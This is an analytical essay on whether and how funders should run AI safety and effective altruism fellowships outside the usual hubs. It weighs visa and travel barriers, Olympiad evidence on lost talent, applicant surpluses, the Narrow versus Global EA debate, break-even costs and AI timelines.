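The timing of the money can matter as much as the amount. One applicant to *EA Global London 2025* needed to apply for a visa immediately but hadn't yet heard about travel support, and couldn't go without it. They had to either risk the fee on a trip that might not happen or wait and perhaps get the visa too late. Africans paid about €60 million in 2024 for rejected visa applications to Europe's Schengen area, according to TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025). Conference grants don't always cover visa fees. EAGxCDMX, the Mexico City conference, covers them only in exceptional cases under its 2026 travel policy. A fellowship can avoid the problem by announcing places and funding together, months ahead, and paying the visa fee even if the visa is refused.

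CEA has got better at directing its travel money. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports that people used about 98% of the travel support approved for the 2025 event, up from 70 to 75% at earlier events. The organisers had tried to give it to people who couldn't attend without it. Making that percentage a target would be risky, though, because the easiest way to reach it would be to stop funding people whose visa applications might fail.

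### Telling the causes apart

Programmes can learn a lot from three numbers they already have: how many people apply, what share of them meet the standard, and what share of those offered a place accept it. Few people apply when few know about the programme, many are rejected when applicants are poorly prepared, and people decline offers when they have visa or money problems.

| Cause | Where people drop out | What a programme can do |
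|---|---|---|
| Distance from the founding hubs | Few apply | Pay a local organiser; hold local events |
| Material in English | Few apply, or many fail on language | Teach and accept applications in other languages |
| Recruitment at elite universities | Few apply, mostly from the same places | Start groups at other universities |
| Advice for rich-country readers | People apply with unsuitable plans, or not at all | Offer career advice from people who know the country |
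| Weak preparation | Many apply, few meet the standard | Run a preparatory course with mentors |
| Visas | People accept, then can't travel | Hold it in the region or online; decide early |
| Low stipends | People decline or leave partway | Match the salary they would give up |
| Weak currency | People decline after seeing the costs | Buy flights directly; pay stipends in dollars |
| Family duties and career risk | People with jobs or dependants decline | Offer part-time places or help with family costs |
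| Scarce local jobs | Fellows finish, then leave the field | Arrange placements, remote work or grants |

The organisers of the 2025 conference in Abuja planned for 200 people and received 917 applications without buying any advertisements. Lack of awareness clearly did not limit attendance at an event of that size, although 917 people are a tiny fraction of Nigeria's population. The organisers rejected more than half of the applicants, but EA Nigeria and colleagues explain that they ran out of room and had to turn down good candidates, so the rejections are poor evidence that applicants were badly prepared.

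Of the 443 people the organisers accepted, 290 came. Visas can't explain all 153 absences, since only 118 of those accepted lived outside Nigeria. At least 35 of the absentees were therefore already in the country. Money probably kept some of them at home. The organisers spent $63,654 on travel support, slightly more than on the conference itself. Some absences are also normal at any event.

The test can go wrong when people expect a barrier. A Nigerian who knows about the American entry suspension may not apply to a fellowship in Berkeley, and the visa problem will then look like a lack of awareness. Applications to EA Global fell from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024, and the organisers list reduced travel support as one possible reason, along with limited marketing and wider trends in the movement. Organisers can check for this by asking local group members why they didn't apply.

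Admission procedures can hide a barrier too. For the 2024 conference in Nigeria, the organisers told some successful applicants that there was no funding for their travel, and confirmed their places only if they could still come. This is a sensible way to fill places, but people who couldn't pay may never be counted as having declined an offer. Similarly, a programme with ten places will reject most applicants however good they are, so it should score everyone against a fixed standard and record how many passed as well as how many got in.

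It's also a mistake to look only for the biggest barrier, because the effects of barriers multiply. Suppose 100 Kenyans apply to an American fellowship that accepts 3% of applicants, and 68% of those accepted fail to get a visa. On average, about one fellow would arrive. Solving the visa problem alone would raise that to three, and training that doubled the acceptance rate would raise it to about two. Doing both would raise it to six.

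Declined offers are the hardest of the three numbers to interpret, since people may decline because of a visa refusal, a sick parent or a better job. Asking them why helps, but they may give the most polite answer. A programme that can teach remotely could offer an online place, with the same stipend, to everyone who turns down a place in person. If most of them accept, travel was probably the obstacle. If they decline the online place too, the organisers should look at the stipend and the hours before spending more on flights.

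## Testing the claim that talented people are being missed

Removing these barriers is only worth the money if strong candidates are waiting behind them. People who argue for regional programmes usually believe that they are, for reasons like these:

1. Ability varies less between countries than the opportunity to develop it does.
2. Poorer countries therefore have many people as able as those already in the field, but nobody has found them.
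3. A search in those countries will therefore produce strong recruits.

The argument can fail at any step. Babies in Kinshasa and Copenhagen may have the same potential, but bad schools could leave few people in Kinshasa ready for research at 22. A gifted Nigerian programmer may be missing from AI safety because Google hired them first. And a search could find excellent people but the field may have no jobs for them.

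No one seems to have directly tested the whole argument in either effective altruism or AI safety. The best evidence on parts of it comes from studies of teenage mathematicians.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

Each country can enter up to six secondary school students in the yearly International Mathematical Olympiad. All contestants face the same six problems, each worth seven points, so a score of 30 means roughly the same for a student from Vietnam as for one from France. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) used these scores to compare people from richer and poorer countries who had been equally good at solving problems as teenagers.

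The sample was the 4,710 people who last competed in the Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The researchers looked up whether each person had a doctorate in mathematics, how many mathematics papers they had published by 2015 and how often those papers had been cited. They then compared people who had earned the same score in the same year.

The scores predict later success. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best departments.

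| Country's income group in 2000 | Share of participants | Fewer papers than equal scorers from rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 11% | 34% |
| Lower middle | 23% | 19% |
| Upper middle | 18% | 8% |

Participants from low-income countries also received 56% fewer citations than rich-country participants with the same score. They were 16 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, a large gap given that only 22% of all participants took one.

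The percentage gaps in papers and citations are somewhat too high. They come from regressions on logarithms, and Agarwal and Gaule read a coefficient of −0.337 as a 34% gap in papers, when an exact conversion gives about 29%. The same correction reduces the citation gap from 56% to about 43%. These are still big differences between people who had done equally well at 18. The total loss is smaller because most participants came from countries where the gap was small or zero. If everyone had published at the rich-country rate, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers and received 17% more citations.

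This is good evidence that able people from poorer countries go on to do less in mathematics, but it isn't evidence that ability is evenly distributed at birth. The comparison starts with people who were already excellent, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of that excellence was innate.

The gap could have other explanations. Students in poorer countries may enter the Olympiad to get into a good university rather than because they love mathematics. They may also train harder for it, in which case the same score would indicate less ability, though Agarwal and Gaule point out that rich countries probably have better training camps. Some participants may have preferred better-paid careers. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry, but they couldn't rule out that many were doing something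 valuable elsewhere.

### What happens to the ones who move

If a poor environment holds people back, those who leave it should do better. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) compared medallists who were working abroad in 2016 with those who were not, adjusting for score, medal year and country of origin.

The paper's regression implies that medallists who moved to the United States produced about five times as much mathematics, weighted by citations, as those who stayed at home, while those who moved to Britain or other countries produced about three times as much. Migrants to the United States were also roughly six times more likely than stayers to speak at the subject's most prestigious congress. The abstract presents "up to six times" as a comparison with migrants to other countries, but in the body of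 the paper it is a comparison with people who stayed. Migrants to the United States produced only about 1.6 times as much citation-weighted work as other migrants.

Moving can't explain all of this. The students whom foreign universities admit are probably more talented or more determined than their scores alone suggest. The researchers also could trace only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest were still in their home countries. A medallist who emigrated, left mathematics and has no online profile would therefore count as someone who stayed and published nothing, which makes staying look worse than it was.

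Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the scientific output of future Olympiad cohorts would rise by 42% if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so. The estimate is probably too high because it treats the whole difference between migrants and stayers as an effect of moving. The published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), raises the estimate to "up to 50 %". It also finds that most of the difference in output is between academics in the United States and academics who stayed at home, rather than between people who entered academia and people who didn't.

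The researchers also surveyed 610 former participants in 2019. Among those from developing countries, 66% had wanted to do their first degree in the United States, but only 25% did. Money seemed to be the main obstacle. Given a hypothetical choice between an unfunded place at a top university, such as Stanford, and a funded place at a lower-ranked one, 81% of respondents from developing countries chose the funded place. When asked about reasons for not applying to American universities, 57% rated tuition or living costs as very important, while only 11 to 15% said the same of the immigration climate.

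Visas would probably matter more in a new survey. According to BUILA's *US visa refusals hit decade high*, the US refused 35% of student visa applications in 2025, up from 23% in 2015, and the refusals are concentrated in Africa and South Asia.

The migration results make it more likely that circumstances, not just preferences, explain the gap between people with equal scores. They are more direct evidence for funding scholarships to leading foreign universities than for funding a three-month fellowship in Nairobi, because nobody in the study had anything like the fellowship.

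### From medallists to fellows

A funder should be cautious about applying these results to African fellowships, because Olympiad medallists have already been discovered. Their national federations selected them and sent them abroad to compete. According to *Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, all the International Science Olympiads together have only about 1,000 medallists a year, so a donor who wanted to help them could write to them directly.

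The studies therefore show that people of known ability lack opportunities, but the case for a regional search depends on there being many more whose ability nobody has noticed. Agarwal and Gaule think there are, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound. They cite an American study in which children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. They also warn that finding people with unnoticed ability in poor countries would be difficult and could be expensive.

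Early schooling may limit how many talented people are ready for a fellowship, and a fellowship for graduates comes too late to do much about that. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's people but produced 48% of the Olympiad participants and 64% of the gold medallists in the sample. Someone from a rich country was therefore about ten times as likely to have won gold as someone from elsewhere. The limit of six students per team distorts this figure, because China's seventh-best student can't compete however good they are. But the only countries with more than 20 million people that had never sent a team were Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

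Still, the gap in gold medals is much smaller than the 63-fold gap between rich and poor countries in the EA Survey. If medals are a rough guide to how many people are well prepared at 18, poor preparation can't fully explain why the movement has so few members in poorer countries. The comparison is very loose, since plenty of brilliant people have no interest in effective altruism, and low-income countries in 2000 included India and Vietnam, whose results may not apply to Kenya or Ghana.

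Mathematics is also unusually easy to mark. Policy work and organising have no equivalent of an Olympiad score, and the skills they require depend more on where someone has worked. Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the AI safety fellowship MATS in late 2025, and heard that policy candidates most often lacked direct experience of government. Much of what they need to know about timing, bureaucracy and relationships can't be learned by reading. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also points out that many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and that some require a particular citizenship.

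This makes the idea of "equally able" people hard to apply. A Ghanaian civil servant might be a weak candidate for a think tank in Washington but better than any MATS fellow at persuading a ministry in Accra. Funders who want that kind of local persuasion don't need the Olympiad studies to justify hiring a Ghanaian.

### The applicants already at the door

Even if a search would find strong people, AI safety may not need to fund one. The field already turns away many applicants, including some it judged to be good. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 are about twice as many as the 1,100 full-time staff counted in 2025.

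MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 completed applications for the sixth cohort, 878 for the seventh, 1,454 for the eighth, 1,296 for the ninth and 2,210 for the tenth, which ran in summer 2026 with about 120 places.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 of these people, with duplicates removed, through the selection process. MATS invited 519 of them to a work test or interview. Mentors ranked 189 as people they might take, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on the waiting list. The 63 on the waiting list already know about AI safety and have passed most of the tests, so offering them places would probably be quicker and cheaper than starting a new search in Zambia.

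Low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus, because people apply to more than one programme. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to ten fellowships with 30 places each. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 300 of the 1,000 people get one. The projected number of graduates also includes some people more than once. In the alumni data behind *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, 13 fellows had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme.

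Rising applications may not mean that entry is getting harder, either. Pivotal, a fellowship that accepts about 3.5% of applicants, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guesses that programmes have expanded about as fast as interest, so the standard for the last person admitted has stayed about the same. Some fellowships leave places empty, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, perhaps because they can't find enough people who meet their requirements. These points reduce the apparent surplus but don't eliminate it.

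### Shortages in the middle of a surplus

A better reply is that the surplus consists mostly of junior researchers, while the field is short of other people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists several kinds:

- **Senior researchers and research managers**, who can supervise the juniors.
- **Policy staff** who also understand the technology, and experienced political operators.
- **Operations staff and field-builders**, especially senior ones who know the field.
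- **Grantmakers**, of whom there are only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide.

It also suggests a possible shortage of leaders and founders but supports this only with anecdotes. The evidence on policy is also thin, and much of it is unpublished or several years old.

Teichman explains how the shortage of senior people creates the surplus of junior ones. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so even organisations with money to hire choose candidates who need almost no supervision. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it.

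This reply strengthens the case for some regional programmes and weakens it for others. One that trains recent graduates to run machine learning experiments would add people where the field already has too many. A programme for Kenyan officials or experienced managers has a much better case. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that a programme fills a shortage just because it takes place in Africa. The large programmes are also starting to respond to the shortages. MATS, for example, added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

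However, experience alone may not get people hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed empty for months, partly because some employers would rather hire nobody than the wrong person. Some of this caution may be sensible, since candidates with impressive CVs sometimes did badly in work trials.

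The sample is small, and most interviewees were applicants with reason to feel frustrated, but it suggests that part of the shortage is in the ability to judge and supervise people. Three organisations reported trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field's own circles, which would presumably affect an accountant from Lagos more than one from London. Multi-day, in-person work tests add travel and visa problems.

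A regional fellowship could help with this if employers already trust its mentors. Teichman found that employers give a lot of weight to a colleague's detailed assessment and very little to a professor's praise. In that case, the fellowship might help mainly by having mentors watch someone work for three months, rather than by finding them. A programme with no well-known mentors would help much less, however talented its fellows were.

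### The best additional person

The other reply is that the field could gain a great deal from an applicant much better than those on the waiting list, even though it gains little from another who is about as good. Suppose a fellowship has 120 places and a search in Africa adds 50 applicants. If they would all rank below 120th, the fellowship gains nothing, but if one would rank tenth, it gains the difference between that person and the one who loses the last place. The fifty-fold difference in Fields Medals suggests that differences between people can be enormous in mathematics. They may be large in AI safety research too, though nobody has measured them as cleanly.

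This is the best reason to keep searching despite the surplus, and it is close to the reasoning behind Narrow EA. It also sets a high standard, because showing that a programme's fellows are competent isn't enough when the waiting lists are full of competent people.

It also requires someone to recognise the exceptional person, which is hard to do from an application. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. MATS concludes that it can hope to screen out people who are likely to struggle, but that ranking candidates within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Each sample had only 55 to 67 fellows. The samples also left out everyone MATS had rejected, so applications probably predict more across the whole applicant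 pool.

If the same is true in Nairobi, an organiser who picks ten fellows from 300 application forms may well miss the best applicant. A cheap first round that lets 50 people do real work would give the organiser a better chance of finding that person.

Funders can test part of the argument before they pay for a search. Large fellowships already hold records of Africans who applied and narrowly missed a place, or who were good enough but couldn't travel. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) calls the first group "near misses" and suggests passing them on to other programmes, but says it is unclear whether data protection law allows organisations to share their details. A large fellowship could avoid the problem by forwarding the regional programme's invitation itself. The regional programme could then give these people the same work test as applicants elsewhere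 and have markers score it without seeing names or countries. If they do as well as the fellows in Berkeley, the field has been missing strong people who were already on record. If the records contain hardly any such people, only a search could show whether strong candidates are rare or just never applied.

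## Deciding whether to concentrate on hubs or spread across regions

Even if there are strong candidates in Nairobi, a donor might find equally strong ones in Boston for less money. In *An elephant in the community building room* (2023), Kaleem argued that the movement should probably look in places like Boston. Kaleem grew up in South Africa, moved to the United States for university in 2016 and spent years organising for the movement there, partly with its funding.

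### The case for Narrow EA

Kaleem starts from the view that influence is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people have far more of it than everyone else. One recruit who becomes a minister may then matter more than a thousand who don't. On this view, organisers should spend their limited time where such careers usually begin. That would mean prioritising the main centres of power in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China, and the world's top 100 or 200 universities.

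Cost is the other half of the argument. Bringing someone from South Africa or India to a conference in Britain or the United States often costs about four times as much as bringing a local attendee, and the organisers may have to sponsor a visa. Kaleem saw no clear sign that people from far away were more skilled or better placed, and thought the movement was far from running out of potential recruits close to its hubs. The shift of money towards AI and biosecurity further weakened the case for recruiting from poorer countries, which have had fewer chances to train people in those subjects. Kaleem felt guilty about their own career for these reasons, since a graduate from Boston could have done the same work without the cost of the move.

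Supporters of Narrow EA can believe that most people can do a lot of good, and that anyone can use the movement's ideas, while still thinking an organiser's next hour should go to someone influential. They can also care about diversity, since ignoring most of the world is a poor way to find its most talented people. For example, they could support funding a very selective fellowship in Nairobi.

Kaleem acknowledged that the post offers little empirical evidence, may undervalue diversity, assumes that money will stay scarce, and might present a false choice between the two strategies. Kaleem wrote that Narrow EA was "probably the thing we should pursue", but later told a commenter that the post hadn't stated a position. I would treat the post's argument as a clear but untested hypothesis.

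### What wider recruitment could buy

The fullest defence of Global EA came from a commenter called freedomandutility, who would still give priority to Oxford and Harvard but objected to putting less influential British universities, such as Durham or Bristol, ahead of Delhi and Nairobi. The two sides may therefore agree on which places to fund first and disagree only about which to fund next.

Money goes further in poorer countries, so the same budget should produce more recruits. Event costs provide some support for this. CEA gives rough costs of $70,000 to $280,000 for its regional EAGx conferences in 2024 and 2025, and $10,000 to $30,000 for smaller summits. These costs vary widely with the local cost of living, and a student organiser who can book a cheap university room can change the projected cost by 30%. But a programme in Nairobi saves on rent and food, not on flights. Counting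 recruits per dollar also makes sense only if the recruits are about equally valuable, which supporters of Narrow EA deny.

**Local knowledge and influence.** Much of the work in biosecurity, global health and farmed animal welfare has to happen in low- and middle-income countries, where outsiders know little and have few contacts. freedomandutility also mentions Japan, where the Aum Shinrikyo cult carried out its attacks, and says Japanese members of the effective altruism community could do more for biosafety there than Americans could.

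I think this is the best reply, but it covers only jobs that depend on access or local understanding. Knowing who runs a ministry in Accra, for example, doesn't help someone study the inner workings of a neural network. When another commenter pointed out that the United Nations hires people from the countries it works in, Kaleem replied by asking how their experience would help with this project. A donor can also get local knowledge by hiring a Ghanaian consultant or funding an existing charity, so a fellowship has to be better than those options too.

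**Cause priorities.** freedomandutility thinks that members' choice of causes depends partly on the culture they grew up in, and that a movement drawing on every culture would get closer to the truth. This is plausible if the newcomers think independently, but much less so if they were selected for agreeing with a reading list from Oxford.

They also need some influence over funding. The same commenter attributes AI and biosecurity funding mainly to the views of a few people at Open Philanthropy, and a hundred new fellows in Lagos wouldn't change those views unless the grantmakers listened to them. Chris Leong, who leans towards Narrow EA, makes a more modest case for funding some non-Western groups as a check on cultural bias. A few good groups would be enough for that. Leong adds that each extra graduate from Oxford or the Ivy League helps less than the one before.

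Because it's hard to know which causes matter most, a privileged group could drift towards the ones that suit it. A commenter called titotal had a similar worry that the movement, having gained real power in AI, might unintentionally use that power to favour people like its own members. The danger is real, but recruiting in more countries does little to protect against it, because a Kenyan graduate with fluent English and three free months may have more in common with a graduate in London than with a farmer in Turkana.

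**Small states.** Every country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, and 54 of its 193 members are African. freedomandutility suggests supporting people who want government careers in very small countries, which could then argue for good ideas in international bodies. Alex D, a firm supporter of Narrow EA, had not seen this argument before and thought it was very good.

It is really an argument for concentrating on influential posts outside the usual places. It probably works better for pandemics than for AI, because a General Assembly vote can't force the United States or China to restrain their AI companies. Small states can still put a subject on the agenda.

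James Herbert thought there was a good chance that it's unethical for a small group to try to guide society without broader participation, regardless of which strategy is most effective. Chris Leong replied in February 2024 that this depends on how serious the emergency is, and that hardly anyone who expected the world to end would do nothing because their group wasn't diverse enough. Leong preferred to think in terms of the responsibility of people with unusual influence to use it for everyone's good and look out for their own blind spots. Herbert called this a good point but was wary of it, since anyone certain enough of an emergency can justify almost anything.

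Leong has a good answer to the idea that the movement should wait, but the movement could also act now while widening participation. However, I don't think Herbert's principle helps fellowships much. Twelve people picked by an organiser don't represent Kenya, and a donor who cares about legitimacy might do better to support public consultation or advice to an elected parliament.

### The 2022 critique and its cases

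Most of that discussion relied on intuition. A year earlier, four members of the movement in Wellington, New Zealand, had looked for concrete cases. *Red-teaming contest* (TheOtherHannah, TJPHutton and colleagues, 2022) compared three examples from health with the common criticisms that the movement is too homogeneous and that its power structures resemble colonialism.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, uses "moral weights", numbers for how much each outcome is worth, to compare charities that save lives with charities that raise incomes. Its staff used to supply these numbers. In 2019 it funded the research organisation IDinsight to ask people in Ghana and Kenya about the same trade-offs. The respondents valued preventing a death 1.7 times as highly as the median GiveWell employee did. Their value for a child under five relative to an older person was 4.9 times the staff median.

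The survey had serious flaws, since respondents could place an infinite value on a life and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. GiveWell provisionally changed its weights but calculated that this wouldn't affect its planned grants in the near term. In 2020 it based 60% of its weights on donors' views, 10% on a former employee's older weights, and 30% on a standard measure of years of life lost, which also stood in for the IDinsight survey. TheOtherHannah and colleagues object that donors probably have the same blind spots as the staff.

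Another case, from outside effective altruism, was New Zealand's Covid vaccination campaign. In August 2021, the government began giving Māori health providers more money and control. That October, 49% of Māori had received two doses, compared with 72% of the whole eligible population. Between early October and early December, vaccinations among Māori rose by 54.7%, about twice the national increase of 27.1%. Māori started from a lower rate, which makes a large percentage rise easier, and many had become eligible late. The providers' vaccination vans and community events probably helped, but these figures can't show by how much.

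The third was Suvita, a charity from the movement's own incubation programme. It encourages parents in India to vaccinate their children, both by text message and through villagers who are good at spreading news. An old estimate of its cost was $1,700 per life saved, compared with about $5,000 for New Incentives, which pays parents to vaccinate. One founder, Varsha Venugopal, grew up in India. When asked whether her co-founder would have found the work harder without someone who knew the country, she said "possibly" and warned that her middle-class experience might differ from that of people elsewhere in India. Suvita's method also drew on a 2018 trial, which founders from outside India could have read too.

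TheOtherHannah and colleagues stated how confident they were in each conclusion:

| Conclusion | Confidence | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low cultural and geographic diversity limits the movement's ability to find and deliver solutions | Relatively strong | Medium, outside longtermist causes |
| Decision-makers lack the information or processes to correct their blind spots | Medium | Relatively small |
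| Power structures with parallels to colonialism and institutional racism damage the movement's reputation | Medium | Hard to determine, and debatable |

Longtermist causes are chosen for their effect on the far future and usually include AI safety, so the critique's strongest claim doesn't apply to most AI safety fellowships. That claim is also narrower than it first looks, because the critics don't say that only insiders can design good programmes. They think insiders are most useful when something works well but few people in a community take it up, as with vaccines, and they'd be content for outsiders to work in partnership with a community or its government.

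### The charge of paternalism

TheOtherHannah and colleagues describe paternalism as the belief that people who receive aid can't develop without white, Western providers. They see something like it in GiveWell's plan for a single set of moral weights, which reminded them of missionaries who were sure they knew what was right for indigenous peoples. They would rather charities gave communities evidence and let them choose.

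A commenter called Rubi replied that saving a child mostly benefits the child, but the IDinsight survey recorded how much other people valued the child's life. Rubi argued that no decent charity would stop saving young children if their community said it didn't care whether they died, so GiveWell needn't defer to a community that values children unusually highly either. TheOtherHannah answered that a community in danger of losing its language might have good reasons to save its elders first. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, doubted that giving governments more control over aid gives recipients more control, especially where those governments aren't democratic.

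Another, older defence is a 2012 post by Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which TheOtherHannah summarises as arguing that health is possibly the best way to give distant communities more agency. I find this fairly persuasive for malaria nets, since a child who survives can later decide what to do with their life. But it leaves open the critics' question of who should choose between nets and cash.

Fellowships are different because the fellows are adults who apply. A funder can still be paternalistic if it decides which problems Kenyans should work on and calls the result Kenyan leadership. The critics recommend sharing the movement's methods without prescribing what people use them for. An AI safety donor can't fully do this because the grant is for AI safety. But the donor can state that purpose in the advertisement, put people from the region on the selection panel, and let fellows dispute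 the usual priorities without losing their stipends. The critics also want more grantmakers from underrepresented regions, which would share power more than adding fellows would.

### How much better a regional recruit would have to be

Kaleem's fourfold figure is about travel, and travel may be a small part of what a programme costs. A break-even calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose each participant costs *c*, and the programme has a chance *p* of causing a valuable career that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The donor then spends *c / p* for each such career. If a regional recruit costs *k* times as much as a recruit near a hub, the two are equally good value when

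*p* (regional) = *k* × *p* (hub)

If travel makes up a share *s* of the cost of a local participant, and costs four times as much for someone from far away, then *k* = 1 + 3*s*. For a conference that spends $1,000 on each local attendee, including $200 for travel, *s* is 0.2 and *k* is 1.6, so a distant attendee needs a 60% higher chance. For a $20,000 fellowship that includes $500 for travel, *k* is only about 1.08. Kaleem's point is therefore serious for conferences but minor for long fellowships.

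All the numbers in this section, including those in the next table, are illustrative. The table starts from that $20,000 fellowship and assumes that one in 20 local participants goes on to a valuable career because of it. Flying someone in adds $1,500 for travel and $1,500 for visa and legal fees. If officials refuse two visas out of three, the programme pays those fees three times, on average, for each fellow who arrives. Training people in their own region costs $12,000 per person, plus $100,000 to set up the programme.

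| Option | Cost per fellow | *k* | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local recruit at the hub | $20,000 | 1 | 5% |
| Flown to the hub, no visa refusals | $23,000 | 1.15 | 5.8% |
| Flown to the hub, two in three refused | $26,000 | 1.3 | 6.5% |
| Trained in the region, 10 fellows | $22,000 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| Trained in the region, 40 fellows | $14,500 | 0.73 | 3.6% |

Local training is cheaper only when enough people share the set-up costs. It can lose that advantage if the organisers pay international stipends and fly in participants. The Cape Town fellowship's budget is around $20,500 per fellow, well above the $12,000 assumed here.

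Moving an event doesn't always save money either. When a commenter suggested holding major conferences outside Britain and the United States, Kaleem replied that a global conference in India would cost more because many attendees would have to fly from America and Europe. If the senior people stayed at home, the conference would be cheap, but newcomers wouldn't meet them. This is less of a problem for a fellowship, which can fly in three mentors instead of 30 fellows.

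The costs in the table differ by less than a factor of two. The chances could easily differ by much more, though nobody has measured them by region. An Oxford student who misses a programme may hear about AI safety from a friend next month, but a student in Lusaka may not, so the same programme could make more difference in Lusaka. Aaron Gertler, replying to Kaleem, compared people from less privileged backgrounds to a runner who starts 50 metres behind, has drawn level after a lap, and so looks likely to win. But a new programme may have weaker mentors, and its fellows may not find jobs.

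The break-even condition also treats all valuable careers as equal. If a regional recruit's valuable career is worth *v* times as much as a hub recruit's, the regional recruit's chance of having one needs to be *k / v* times as high. For a health official who can get a policy adopted in Ghana, *v* might be 2 or more. A supporter of Narrow EA might put it at 0.1 for most other people, because a hub is more likely to produce someone with enormous influence. With *k* at 1.15, the regional recruit would then need a chance 11.5 times as high. The two sides mainly disagree about *v*, so cheaper flights wouldn't settle the dispute.

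Several commenters made much the same point to Kaleem. Linch estimated the one-off cost of moving someone at perhaps $5,000 to $100,000, which is small compared with a lifetime of useful work. Yellow argued that if a hire is worth making, the airfare will rarely change the decision, because the staff time needed to vet a local candidate may cost more. levin pointed out that the graduate from Boston would have had to give up other useful work to do Kaleem's job.

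Evidence about what leads people into these careers comes mostly from those who already have them. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who worked, or were likely to work, on catastrophic risks. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named the movement's conferences. This is decent evidence that such programmes can change careers, but it doesn't give a value for *p*, because it leaves out everyone who joined a group and then lost interest. Respondents also couldn't name groups that didn't exist, so the survey doesn't measure what a new group in Kampala might achieve.

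### If advanced AI arrives soon

A commenter, Michael_PJ, wondered whether Narrow EA reflects a belief that advanced AI is close. Building a community in Nigeria now could be an excellent investment if the country is a global power in 50 years, but it looks much worse if the decisions that matter most come within two years.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by the end of 2027, about a year away as of December 2026, one of today's leading American companies would very probably build the decisive systems, and outreach to students would be worth much less than in the slower cases. Building an AI safety community in China also looks better with more time, because it would take years and China would probably have more influence by then.

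One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects very capable AI in 2028. They guess that half the people who start serious AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and they would already spend less on the early steps of the pipeline. They accept that this applies much less to policy and communications. Another reply is more optimistic, on the grounds that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. On that view, expecting very capable AI soon mainly weakens the case for programmes for school pupils.

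To include this in the break-even condition, let *q* be the chance that advanced AI makes the work irrelevant before a programme produces results. The chance of causing a valuable career then has to be 1 / (1 − *q*) times as high as before. If *q* is 20% for a programme that takes a year to produce results, the required chance is 1.25 times as high. If *q* is 60% for one that takes five years, it is 2.5 times as high. These percentages are again only illustrations.

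I don't think short forecasts are an argument against Africa as such, because the same penalty applies at a hub. A Kenyan regulator with ten years' experience could be useful in months, while a first-year student at Harvard may need four years. Short forecasts count most against regional programmes that have to find an organiser and build a group before they can recruit fellows.

Short AI timelines reduce the value of regional influence over crucial decisions about AI. If a few American companies make those decisions in 2027, a Ghanaian official will have little say in them. That official could still help Ghana prepare for the consequences, which has some value but isn't what most AI safety donors want to fund.

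Donors also shouldn't plan only for the earliest forecast for advanced AI. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now may achieve most if AI arrives soon, but that money goes further if it arrives around 2035, because there is time to train people and start organisations. Forethought calls this a rough note and isn't very confident in it. A commenter on Bergal's post expects a lot of new funding from donors connected to the AI company Anthropic. If that happens, good people and projects would be scarcer than money, the opposite of what Kaleem assumed in 2023. Programmes take time to set up, which is a reason to start some before the money arrives.

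I would therefore put most of a regional budget into programmes that can place experienced people within about a year. A donor who thinks there's a good chance of having until 2035 could reasonably fund student groups too.

### What funders say they do

Kaleem suspected that CEA and Open Philanthropy had already chosen Narrow EA without announcing it. They do favour elite universities. In a CEA post about campus jobs, Claire Zabel, who had granted tens of millions of dollars to build the movement, suggested that top universities might be the best place in the world to recruit.

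Their written rules are more open than that. In *AMA*, Bergal and Zabel explained in 2022 that Open Philanthropy would fund student organisers at any university, including those outside Britain and the United States. Bergal was also willing to relax two of her criteria, truth-seeking and a strong understanding of the subject, for organisers far from any hub. Her reasons were that fewer people there have heard the ideas, a better organiser is less likely to turn up in the next few years, and a distant group has less effect on the movement's culture. By the time of the post, Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated directly.

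The grants that followed reached some places outside the usual centres. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists about $7.6 million in grants from 2022 to 2025, with Ateneo de Manila University in the Philippines among the locations. Open Philanthropy also used to fund promising foreign students at top American and British universities, but has permanently closed that scheme.

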